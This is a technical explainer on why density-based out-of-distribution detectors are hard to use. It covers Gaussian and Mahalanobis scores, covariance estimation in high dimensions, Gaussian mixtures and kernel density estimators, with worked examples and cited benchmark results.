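# Why density-based out-of-distribution detectors are hard to use

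## How a density-based detector works

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID); the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD). A density-based detector uses a probability model fitted to ID data and flags any input to which that model gives a low density. The method dates from the early 1990s. It is simple to describe but hard to use well, mostly because of problems with fitting the probability model.

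An image classifier needs such a detector because it usually has no way to answer "none of these". It usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one across a fixed list of classes. Every input therefore gets one of those labels, often with high confidence. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, recall an experiment in which rotating a handwritten digit made a network predict a different digit with high confidence.

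*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car built for the European market. On a Chinese road, the camera captures signs that were not in the training set. The network still assigns each sign a European class, and the planning software acts on that class. A second component that recognised a sign as unfamiliar could warn the driver or hand over control. The paper also notes that the network may have failed to learn a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images.

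A density-based detector needs only ID data, so it avoids a problem with training a second classifier to tell ID inputs from OOD ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), explains that such a classifier does well on the kinds of OOD data in its training set but fails on other kinds, and there are endlessly many of those.

### Four steps

The detector starts from a trained classifier. The layers before the last one form the encoder, f, which turns an input x into a vector of features, z = f(x), with anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand entries. The last layer turns z into class scores. Some detectors skip the encoder and model the raw pixels. Those that use features leave the encoder unchanged, so an engineer can add one to a trained network without retraining it. Researchers call these detectors post-hoc.

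The engineer next passes ID examples through the encoder, collects their feature vectors and fits a probability model p to them, usually by maximum likelihood. This means choosing, from some family of models, the one that gives the collected vectors the highest average log-density. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the true distribution and the model. A density value can exceed one, so it is not a probability. Only the integral of the density over a region gives the probability of landing there. This does not affect the detector, which uses density only to rank inputs.

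The third step gives a new input its score, the negative log-density:

s(x) = −log p(f(x))

A higher score means a more suspicious input. Taking the logarithm of the density leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged and helps because a density over hundreds of features can be too small or too large for a computer to store. Some authors flip the sign, so that high scores mark normal inputs.

Finally, the engineer picks a threshold λ, usually by scoring ID examples that weren't used to fit the model and setting λ at the value below which 95% of the scores fall. A flexible model gives its training points higher densities than new points from the same distribution, so a threshold based on training points would flag too many normal inputs. Using held-out examples sets the false-alarm rate at about 5% without requiring any OOD examples, but the engineer still doesn't know how many OOD inputs the detector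 will catch.

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number z, which follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 on ID data. The density is p(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π), so the score, −log p(z), is z²/2 + 0.919. For 95% of ID data, z is between −1.96 and 1.96, so the threshold is 1.96²/2 + 0.919, or 2.84.

| Feature value z | Density p(z) | Score −log p(z) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.92 | accept |
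| 1 | 0.242 | 1.42 | accept |
| −1.5 | 0.130 | 2.04 | accept |
| 1.96 | 0.058 | 2.84 | threshold |
| −2.5 | 0.018 | 4.04 | flag |
| 3 | 0.004 | 5.42 | flag |

The rule therefore flags every value whose absolute value is above about 1.96. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many other rules would also keep 95% of the ID data from this Gaussian, such as accepting everything below 1.645 or everything except a narrow interval around zero. Among these rules, the density rule has the smallest accepted region, which is a sensible choice if OOD inputs land where ID inputs are rare.

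### Bishop's oil pipelines and the models that followed

Later authors usually trace the idea to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop was concerned that companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could demonstrate that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine service. Novel inputs were an important potential source of errors. Bishop studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, proposed a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and tried it on a network that monitored oil flow in multi-phase pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh describe the associated rule as accepting the points whose density exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the accepted region holds, for instance, 95% of the probability.

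Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, grew a mixture of Gaussians to represent the "normal" states of a system and used it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. To keep hand-picked thresholds to a minimum, they also used the threshold from training to screen new data.

Nalisnick and colleagues give the intuition behind all such schemes, which is that the classifier probably had too few training examples in low-density regions to make a reliable decision there, so it should abstain.

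Most density-based detectors since then have used one of three types of model. A Gaussian describes the data by a mean and a covariance matrix, and a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) is a weighted sum of several Gaussians. A kernel density estimator (KDE) places a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps, whose width is called the bandwidth. A deep generative model is a neural network that itself represents the data distribution. For example, a normalizing flow does this by passing a simple distribution through a chain of invertible transformations.

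### How researchers measure success

Setting the threshold requires no OOD data, but evaluating the detector does. Researchers treat one dataset as ID and another with different classes as OOD, then compare the scores. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random ID input, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

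If the features of some OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1, the one-dimensional detector accepts about 15% of them, and its AUROC is about 97%. If the mean is 1 instead, the detector accepts 83% and its AUROC falls to 64%. The fitted density and the threshold are the same in both cases, so a single performance figure for a detector means little unless it comes with a description of the OOD data.

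Researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which barely resemble it. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, Valdenegro-Toro lists CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes, as near-OOD and the handwritten digits of MNIST as far-OOD. Benchmarks assign these labels to whole datasets in advance, but a dataset that looks very different from the training data to a person may not be far from it in a particular encoder's features.

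A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly in use, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no engineer would choose. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With the classifier's highest softmax probability as the score, the AUROC was 89.9%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted 67.5% of the house numbers. The plain version of the paper's own score, which uses Gaussians fitted to the features, had an AUROC of 93.9% and still accepted 45.5%.

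### Four families with disputed borders

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts detectors into four families. Classification-based detectors rely largely on the classifier, and the simplest uses its highest softmax probability. Distance-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from the class centres or the training points. Reconstruction-based detectors use a network trained to compress and rebuild ID inputs, which is expected to rebuild OOD inputs badly. Density-based detectors explicitly model the ID data with a probabilistic model and flag test inputs in its low-density regions.

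The scheme is tidy until one tries to place the score of Lee and colleagues. They fit one Gaussian per class to the features, with a single covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This is the distance from the mean after rescaling by the covariance, so that a step in a direction where the data vary a lot counts for less than the same step in a direction where they hardly vary. For a Gaussian with mean μ in d dimensions, the log-density is

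log p(z) = −½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π

The first term is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the other two do not depend on z. For a single Gaussian, the distance and the negative log-density therefore rank all inputs in the same order, and any threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other. In the one-dimensional example, the Mahalanobis distance is |z|, so the density threshold became a threshold of 1.96 on |z|.

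With several classes, the match is close but not exact, because the full density sums over the classes, whereas the score of Lee and colleagues uses only the nearest one. If the classes have equal weight, the two log-densities differ by at most the logarithm of the number of classes (about 2.3 for ten classes), and the difference is nearly constant wherever one class dominates. The match depends more on the classes sharing a covariance. If each class has its own, the middle term varies from class to class, so the nearest class by distance may not have the highest density.

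Lee and colleagues recognized that their method involves both density and distance. They remark that the score corresponds to the log of the probability density, and they call the underlying classifier both generative and distance-based. Yang and colleagues discuss the method under both density-based and distance-based methods, and also cite it among the post-hoc classification-based ones. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) class it as density-based in *MOOD*, a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials.

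Nearest-neighbour detectors can also be classed as either density-based or distance-based. They score an input by the distance r from its features to the k-th nearest of the N training points, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that this distance can serve as a local density estimate. A ball of radius r around the input contains k of the N points, so it holds roughly k/N of the probability. Its volume in d dimensions is proportional to r to the power d. Dividing the probability by the volume gives a density whose negative logarithm is d log r plus a constant, so a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. Yang and colleagues nevertheless class nearest neighbours as distance-based and praise them for imposing no distributional assumption on the features, although the KDE, which they class as density-based, does not assume a particular form of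 distribution either.

We can call a detector density-based if it fits an explicit probability model. A detector that fits a Gaussian therefore counts, whatever its score is called, but nearest-neighbour distance narrowly does not. The definition matters because someone who classifies Mahalanobis distance, which uses a fitted Gaussian, as a distance method can conclude that density methods perform poorly even though one of the simplest of them does well.

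### What the one-dimensional case hides

In the example above, the Gaussian was already known. If an engineer had needed to estimate it, a thousand ID points would have given the standard deviation to within about 2%. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, and the model must also capture how they vary together, so a density fitted to a thousand points has a large estimation error even when its form is right.

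More flexible models can fit more complicated shapes, but they need more data as the dimension grows and often more computation for each new input. For this reason, Yang and colleagues consider classic density estimators better suited to low-dimensional data, and they report that these estimators have computational and scaling problems in computer vision.

In the example, the features were known to be Gaussian. Valdenegro-Toro observes that in practice the true form is often unknown, and density estimation becomes a problem of misspecification, in which the assumed family does not contain the true distribution. An engineer can compare the fitted model with held-out ID data, but those data are scarcest in the low-density regions, where the detector makes its decisions. Before deployment, there may also be no examples of the unusual inputs to test the detector on.

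## Gaussian and Gaussian mixture models: too many parameters for the data

A Gaussian is about the simplest density an engineer can fit to a network's features, yet at the width of a modern image network it has millions of parameters. The usual model for a classifier with C classes gives each class its own Gaussian and adds them up:

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_C N(z; μ_C, Σ_C)

Here π_c is the share of training examples in class c, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of that class's features. The training examples carry labels, so fitting takes a single pass through them. Each mean is the average of the class's feature vectors, and each covariance is the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over the same vectors. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates. Some detectors then use −log p(z) as the score. Others use the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, which, with Σ for the shared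 covariance, is

s(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues chose this form because of its link to the softmax. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for all classes and cancels when comparing them. The remaining class scores are linear in z, like those a softmax layer computes. But many non-Gaussian features also suit a softmax layer, so an accurate classifier is weak evidence that the features are Gaussian.

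### Counting the entries

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so for d features it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two widely used image networks, produce 2,048 features per image, so the covariance matrix has 2,098,176 distinct entries. ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, or about 1,300 per class. Fitting a separate covariance matrix for each class would mean estimating about 2.1 billion entries from those images.

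With only 1,300 images in a class, the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed at all, let alone accurately. A covariance matrix computed from n points has rank at most n − 1, so the fitted class has no variance in roughly 750 of the 2,048 directions. The matrix therefore has no inverse Σ_c⁻¹, which the distance needs in order to divide by the variance in each direction.

Computing time is also a problem, though less often. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that estimating a covariance for 10,000 features took at most a few minutes on a desktop processor, but that the time rose abruptly with more features. Segmentation networks produce more than 10,000, so the paper's detector first projects them to a lower dimension.

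### Training points look closer than new ones

Having more points than features makes the fitted covariance invertible, but it can still be badly wrong. Suppose the features of one class are Gaussian and an engineer fits a mean and covariance to n points from that class. With the true mean and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance would follow a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom (*Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality*, 2019), so its average would be d. With the fitted values, the average depends on whether the points were used in the fit.

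On the training points, the squared distances add up to (n − 1)d whatever the data look like, because the sample covariance S (with divisor n − 1) cancels against its own inverse. Their average is

d(n − 1)/n

which is almost exactly d, however bad the fit. A new point from the same distribution played no part in the fit. Its offset from the fitted mean includes the error in that mean, which contributes a factor of 1 + 1/n. The larger effect comes from S⁻¹, which for Gaussian data overshoots the true inverse on average by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2). The average squared distance of a new point is therefore

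(1 + 1/n) · d(n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

The table gives both averages for n = 5,000, the number of training images per class in CIFAR-10. The last column is for a threshold that flags 5% of the training points.

| Features d | Average, training points | Average, new ID points | New ID points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 131 | about 8% |
| 512 | 512 | 571 | about 58% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,288 | over 99% |
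| 2,048 | 2,048 | 3,471 | practically all |

The overshoot comes from the smallest fitted variances. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances fitted to 5,000 points in 2,048 dimensions range from about 0.13 to 2.7, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory. The smallest are in directions where these 5,000 points happen to be bunched together. New points aren't bunched in those directions, so dividing their squared deviations by 0.13 inflates them nearly eightfold.

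Choosing the threshold on held-out ID data corrects the false-alarm rate, but the detector is still less sensitive than it would be with the exact mean and covariance. Suppose the data has d features, and the OOD points have the same covariance as the ID data but a mean r standard deviations away. With exact parameters, the squared Mahalanobis distances of the OOD points are larger than those of the ID points by r² on average, and the ID values have a standard deviation of √(2d). Estimating the parameters from n training points increases both the average difference and the standard deviation, but it increases the standard deviation more. For large n and d, the ratio of the difference to the standard deviation is multiplied by about √(1 − d/n), which is 0.77 for 5,000 points and 2,048 features.

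For r = 8 and d = 2,000, this gives an AUROC of about 76% for the exact Gaussian and about 71% for one fitted to 5,000 points. Most of the difficulty at that distance would remain even with unlimited data, because it comes from adding up 2,000 squared terms, nearly all of them noise.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc simulated this situation in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (ICCS 2022). They drew n training points and n test points from a standard Gaussian, fitted a mean and covariance to the training points, and compared the distances of the two sets. With 2,000 features and n = 5,000, chosen to match ResNet-101 and CIFAR-10, they concluded that an OOD input would stand out only at a distance above 62. With n = 20,000, the threshold was 50. The formula gives typical distances of 58 and 47 for new ID points, so 62 and 50 mark the outer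 edge of the normal inputs. They also tried the minimum covariance determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers, but it widened the gap between training and test points.

They then added OOD points shifted by r = 8. At n = 5,000 they judged the detector unable to tell these from ID test points. Their measure of separation was 39 at n = 5,000 and 154 at n = 50,000. This increase overstates the benefit of the extra training data, because the measure is a Welch t-statistic, which grows with the square root of the number of test points, and the test sets were also ten times larger. The larger test sets account for a factor of 3.2. The better fit contributed a factor of about 1.25, close to what the √(1 − d/n) rule predicts. For OOD points at r = 32, the errors in the fitted model no longer mattered.

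Another of their simulations shows the worst case, with exactly as many training points as features. It had two ID classes with one shared covariance, 2,000 features and 1,000 training points per class. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 50%. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, scored above 80% on the same data. With 10,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis detector came much closer to LOF.

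### What each remedy assumes

The most common remedy is to share one covariance matrix across all classes, as Lee and colleagues do. The matrix is estimated from every example's deviation from its own class mean, so on ImageNet it draws on 1.28 million vectors and has almost no estimation error. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the shortage of examples per class as the reason for sharing. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) calls density estimation in high dimensions intractable and the shared-covariance model a reasonable approximation to it.

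Using one covariance matrix for all classes assumes that every class spreads out by the same amount in the same directions. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) tested this assumption on ImageNet with 768 features from a vision transformer. The covariances of the 1,000 classes differed systematically more than sampling noise alone would produce if all the classes shared one matrix, so the assumption is false there.

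Linderman and colleagues built a model in which each class has its own covariance, pulled towards the shared one with a strength that the data determine. Even with this safeguard, the model did worse on ImageNet than the plain shared-covariance score, with an AUROC of 70.7% against 79.0% for near-OOD data and 86.3% against 92.6% for far-OOD data. On CIFAR-10, with 512 features and 5,000 images per class, the per-class model did better, with 90.6% against 85.4% for near-OOD data and 93.5% against 90.2% for far-OOD data. Whether the more realistic model does better appears to depend mostly on how many examples each class has per feature.

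A diagonal covariance keeps only the variance of each feature, which cuts the parameters in each matrix from 2,098,176 to 2,048. It assumes that the features vary independently within a class. Linderman and colleagues weakened this assumption by first rotating the features onto the axes of the shared covariance. Their diagonal model also used data from other classes to help estimate each class's variances. On ImageNet, it reached 80.6% on near-OOD data, slightly better than the shared covariance matrix, and 90.9% on far-OOD data, slightly worse.

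Shrinkage keeps the correlations but blends the estimate with a sphere:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / d) I

The factor tr Σ / d is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. Every direction now has at least α times the average variance, so the matrix always has an inverse. The method assumes that very small fitted variances are mostly due to chance in the sample. Ledoit and Wolf's version computes α from the data by minimising the expected squared error of the matrix.

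Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested shrinkage on chatbots that must recognise requests they aren't designed to handle. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa, which has 768 features, on five examples per type of request. One experiment showed that the covariance estimate, rather than the features, limited detection. With the network held fixed, a covariance computed from the 60 available examples gave an AUROC of 85.0%, while one computed from about 30,000 examples, which a real developer would not have, gave 98.9%. Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples.

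Shrinkage with α = 0.1 recovered much of that loss without extra data. On a version of the same dataset with only three request types and 15 training examples, it raised the AUROC from 71.4% to 94.9%, compared with 93.0% for the highest softmax probability. On a dataset with 150 types and ten examples of each, shrinkage made no difference (96.1% either way) because the 1,500 examples were enough for the ordinary estimate. The Ledoit–Wolf version did about as well as the fixed α throughout.

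*ReMaD* (2026) treats the small variances more drastically. Its detector keeps the highest-variance directions, up to 95% of the total variance, and drops the rest as noise that the distance would magnify. This assumes that OOD inputs don't stand out from ID inputs in the dropped directions, which nobody can confirm from ID data. *MahaVar* (2026) describes another adjustment, by Müller and Hein, who rescale every feature vector to the same length so that the classes fit the Gaussian form better.

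None of these repairs is reliably best. Maciejewski and colleagues compared the options on real features from two networks, a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 (2,048 features) and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100 (1,664 features). The entries are AUROC in percent, and "Euclidean" means plain distance to the class mean.

| ID and OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared | Separate | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
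| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 73.4 |

On CIFAR-10, sharing one covariance matrix reduced the estimation error. The gap between training and test distances, measured as a t-statistic, fell from 40.1 with separate matrices to 8.8. The shared-covariance detector was still the worst of the five on both near-OOD pairs.

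One possible reason the Mahalanobis distance does poorly on near-OOD data is that noise builds up over many features. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) writes the squared distance as a sum over the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, where each term is the squared offset along an eigenvector divided by the variance along it. For near-OOD data, many of these terms are similar for ID and OOD inputs and obscure the few that differ. The paper proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, so that the uninformative terms largely cancel. In tests by Linderman and colleagues, this raised the near-OOD AUROC from 58.9% to 80.2% for CIFAR-100, but by only about one point for ImageNet.

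### Fitting a mixture without labels

One Gaussian per class describes a single oval cloud. If a class falls into several clumps, or if the data have no labels, the engineer can fit a Gaussian mixture with K components. The formula is the same as for the class model, but nobody knows which component a training point belongs to. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by alternating two steps. The first uses the current parameters to compute r_ik, the probability that component k produced point i:

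r_ik = π_k N(z_i; μ_k, Σ_k) / p(z_i)

The second step of EM recomputes every weight, mean and covariance as an average in which point i counts for component k in proportion to r_ik. Neither step can lower the likelihood, so EM climbs to a peak, which may not be the highest one. A different starting point can lead to a different mixture, which flags different inputs. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) starts from k-means clusters, which is common and sensible, but the clusters k-means finds also depend on where it starts.

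The engineer must also choose K. Asadi uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which picks the K with the smallest value of

−2 log L + m log N

where L is the maximised likelihood, m the number of free parameters and N the number of training points. With 64 features, each additional component brings 2,145 parameters. At 3,000 training points, it pays for itself only if it raises the total log-likelihood by about 8,600. The criterion rewards a good description of the ID data, and the K that achieves this need not be the one that best exposes OOD inputs.

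The likelihood of a mixture also has no upper limit, which leads to collapsed components. If a component's mean sits on one training point and its variance shrinks towards zero, the density at that point grows without bound. Collapse is much easier with many features. Any 2,048 points in 2,048 dimensions lie on a hyperplane, so a component responsible for only those points can collapse onto it as its variance in the perpendicular direction shrinks to zero. Software usually adds a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix to prevent this. If the constant is too small, the component still gives an extremely high density to a thin region that new ID points will miss.

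Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling*, keep the covariance matrices small. They project an image's features into 8,192 attributes, split these into 32 groups of 256, and give every class one Gaussian per group. A 256-dimensional covariance has 32,896 entries, so 1,300 images can at least produce an invertible one. They also train the encoder jointly with the model, so that the attributes gather around the class centres. The determinants of the covariance matrices still caused numerical overflow, so they replaced the density with a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances. This sum leaves out the determinants, so it is no longer the mixture's density.

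Asadi also measured how mixtures perform as the number of features grows, using seven public datasets that include network traffic, mammograms and handwritten digits. In each of five random splits, every detector learned from 60% of the normal points and then scored the other 40% together with the anomalies. Asadi used BIC to choose the number of components, from one to ten. The last column gives the false-alarm rate on held-out data when the target was 1%.

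| Dataset | Features | GMM AUROC | LOF AUROC | GMM false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.0% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 1.1% |
| Mammography | 6 | 87.1 | 84.5 | 1.1% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 1.1% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 1.1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 95.6 | 97.8 | 1.8% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 85.9 | 97.4 | 4.1% |

The large gap to LOF appears only at 64 features, so it rests on one dataset, which differs from the others in more than its dimension. The GMM still beat the other five detectors on that dataset, including an isolation forest (84.9%) and an autoencoder (71.6%). The false-alarm column is more convincing, because theory predicts it. Asadi set the thresholds from the scores of training points, and the gap between these and the scores of new points should produce too many false alarms. On Optdigits, the actual rate was 1.2% for a target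 of 0.1%.

Even a correctly fitted mixture can fail if it uses a distance threshold meant for low-dimensional data. A typical point from a d-dimensional Gaussian lies about √d standard deviations from its centre, or 8 at 64 features. Asadi's method monitors a stream of data by counting the points that lie more than a fixed radius from every component. With the usual radius of three standard deviations, it flagged essentially every point at 36 and 64 features, and its AUROC for detecting contaminated stretches of the stream was exactly 50%. With a radius taken from the chi-square distribution for the right number of features, the AUROC rose to 100% at 36 features and 89% at 64.

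### Where one Gaussian per class does well

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, left the density model simple and worked on the encoder. They fit one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance, and score an input by its density under the resulting mixture. Their concern was feature collapse, in which an encoder maps OOD inputs onto the region that ID inputs occupy. No density model can separate inputs after that. They therefore encourage the encoder to satisfy

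K_L · dist(x₁, x₂) ≤ dist(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · dist(x₁, x₂)

for some positive constants K_L and K_U. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart in feature space, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from moving the features far. Two devices push the network towards these bounds. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch distances. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so that differences between inputs survive.

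With a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, the method reached an AUROC of 97.9% on SVHN, 91.3% on CIFAR-100 and 91.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Softmax entropy from the same kind of network reached 94.4%, 89.4% and 88.4%. An ensemble of five networks, which takes five times as much computation to train and run, reached 97.7%, 92.1% and 90.9% using the better of two scores on each dataset. The method did not reduce classification accuracy. The setup favoured the Gaussians, since this network has 640 features and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so √(1 − d/n) is 0.93.

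On ImageNet, the density score had an advantage over softmax entropy, but it was small in absolute terms. The OOD data were ImageNet-O, a set of images of unfamiliar objects chosen because a standard classifier labelled them confidently. The density score reached 59.4% with a ResNet-50 and 63.2% with a wider version, while softmax entropy stayed near 50%. With a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the density score fell to 51.7%. Mukhoti and colleagues interpreted this as support for constraining the encoder, although VGG-16 differs from the ResNets in other ways too.

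The method remains in use, and the software library *probly* (2026) implements it. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) fits the same class Gaussians to features from intermediate layers. It first reduces the number of features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of highest variance.

Gaussians have also had some success inside language models, on the related task of predicting which answers are wrong. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) studied this task with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. Earlier detectors averaged a model's hidden states over the whole answer and computed one Mahalanobis distance, but on most datasets these scores ranked answers no better than chance. Vazhentsev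 and colleagues instead computed a distance for every token (a word fragment) and averaged the distances. They fitted the mean and covariance only to tokens from answers that had passed a correctness check.

This improved the ranking on nearly every dataset. Part of the gain may come from having more vectors to estimate the covariance matrix. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so a few thousand averaged answers are barely enough for the estimate, and the tokens supply many more vectors.

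Their best detectors add a linear regression that combines the distances from all layers with the model's own probability for its answer. The regression learns from answers marked right or wrong, so these detectors are no longer purely density-based. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect ranking, one such detector scored 0.82 for Llama on the multiple-choice test MMLU, while the answer's probability alone scored 0.41. On summaries of news articles, the detector scored 0.02 and the probability alone scored 0.10. The detectors added 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers added 315% to 700%.

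Performance dropped when the training and test questions came from different datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below the 0.28 achieved by the answer's probability alone. A variant that combines the regression's output with the answer's probability performed better and had the best average rank across the datasets.

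## Kernel density estimators: why they scale badly

With a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, the engineer commits to a shape for the density before knowing whether the features have it. A kernel density estimator (KDE) avoids that commitment by averaging small bumps centred on the training points:

p̂(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ)/h) / h^d

Here z₁ to z_n are the training features, d is the number of features, K is the shape of the bump and h is the bandwidth. With the usual Gaussian bump this becomes

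p̂(z) = (2πh²)^(−d/2) · (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/(2h²))

Fitting the model means storing the data and choosing the bandwidth h. *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth and only slightly on the shape of the bump. The notes also advise rescaling the features to equal variance first, because the same h applies to all of them.

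Suppose the encoder outputs one number and the six training values form two clusters, at 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 and at 5.0, 5.3 and 5.6. A new ID input maps to 1.45, inside the first cluster, and an OOD input maps to 3.3, between the two. The table gives the score −log p̂ at three bandwidths.

| Bandwidth h | Training value 1.3 | New ID value 1.45 | OOD value 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.2 | 26.2 | 3,611 |
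| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 2.35 | 2.24 |

At h = 0.02, the density consists of isolated spikes, so the new ID value gets a far higher score than the two training values on either side of it. At h = 3, the two clumps merge into one hump that peaks at 3.3, so the OOD input gets the lowest score of the three. Only the middle bandwidth gives the two ID values similar scores and the OOD value a high one.

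The usual way to pick h is leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each training point in turn and checks how well the remaining points predict it. In the lecture notes' example, with 1,000 draws from a density with five narrow spikes, cross-validation chose h = 0.05, which recovered the spikes reasonably well. A bandwidth ten times smaller gave a jagged curve, and one ten times larger smoothed the spikes away. The method needs no OOD data, but it breaks down and chooses a bandwidth of zero if the data contain exact duplicates or lie on a lower-dimensional surface, such as a circle in the plane. Network features may well lie close to such a surface.

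### How many points a KDE needs

The error of a KDE has two parts. Blurring the data with bumps of width h shifts the density by an amount proportional to h², which adds h⁴ to the squared error. Random variation adds a term proportional to 1/(nh^d), because only about nh^d of the training points lie close enough to a query to count. Widening the bumps reduces the second term and increases the first. The best compromise is a bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), and the mean squared error then shrinks like

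n^(−4/(d+4))

Halving the error of a kernel density estimator requires 2^((d+4)/4) times as many training points, where d is the number of features. The multiplier is 2.4 for one feature, about 131,000 for 64 features, and 2¹²⁹, or about 7 × 10³⁸, for 512 features.

According to a theorem in the same notes, no method can beat this rate for every density with bounded second derivatives. The notes call precise estimation in high dimensions "hopeless". A Gaussian model avoids this limit only because it assumes much more about the density than smoothness.

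The best-known illustration comes from a 1986 textbook by the statistician Bernard Silverman. He asked how many points a KDE needs to estimate a standard Gaussian density at its centre with a relative mean squared error below 0.1, using the best bandwidth for that point. For Gaussian bumps, the relative error has an exact formula:

((1 + h²)^(−d/2) − 1)² + (1/n) · [h^(−d) (2 + h²)^(−d/2) − (1 + h²)^(−d)]

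Minimising it over h gives the following figures, which match Silverman's.

| Features d | Training points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

The same formula gives about 19 million points for 12 features and more than 10⁵⁴ for 64. *The curse of dimensionality* makes a similar comparison using only the convergence rate. If the constants in the error bound stay the same, a KDE that needs 100 points in one dimension needs 63,096 in eight dimensions to keep the same bound.

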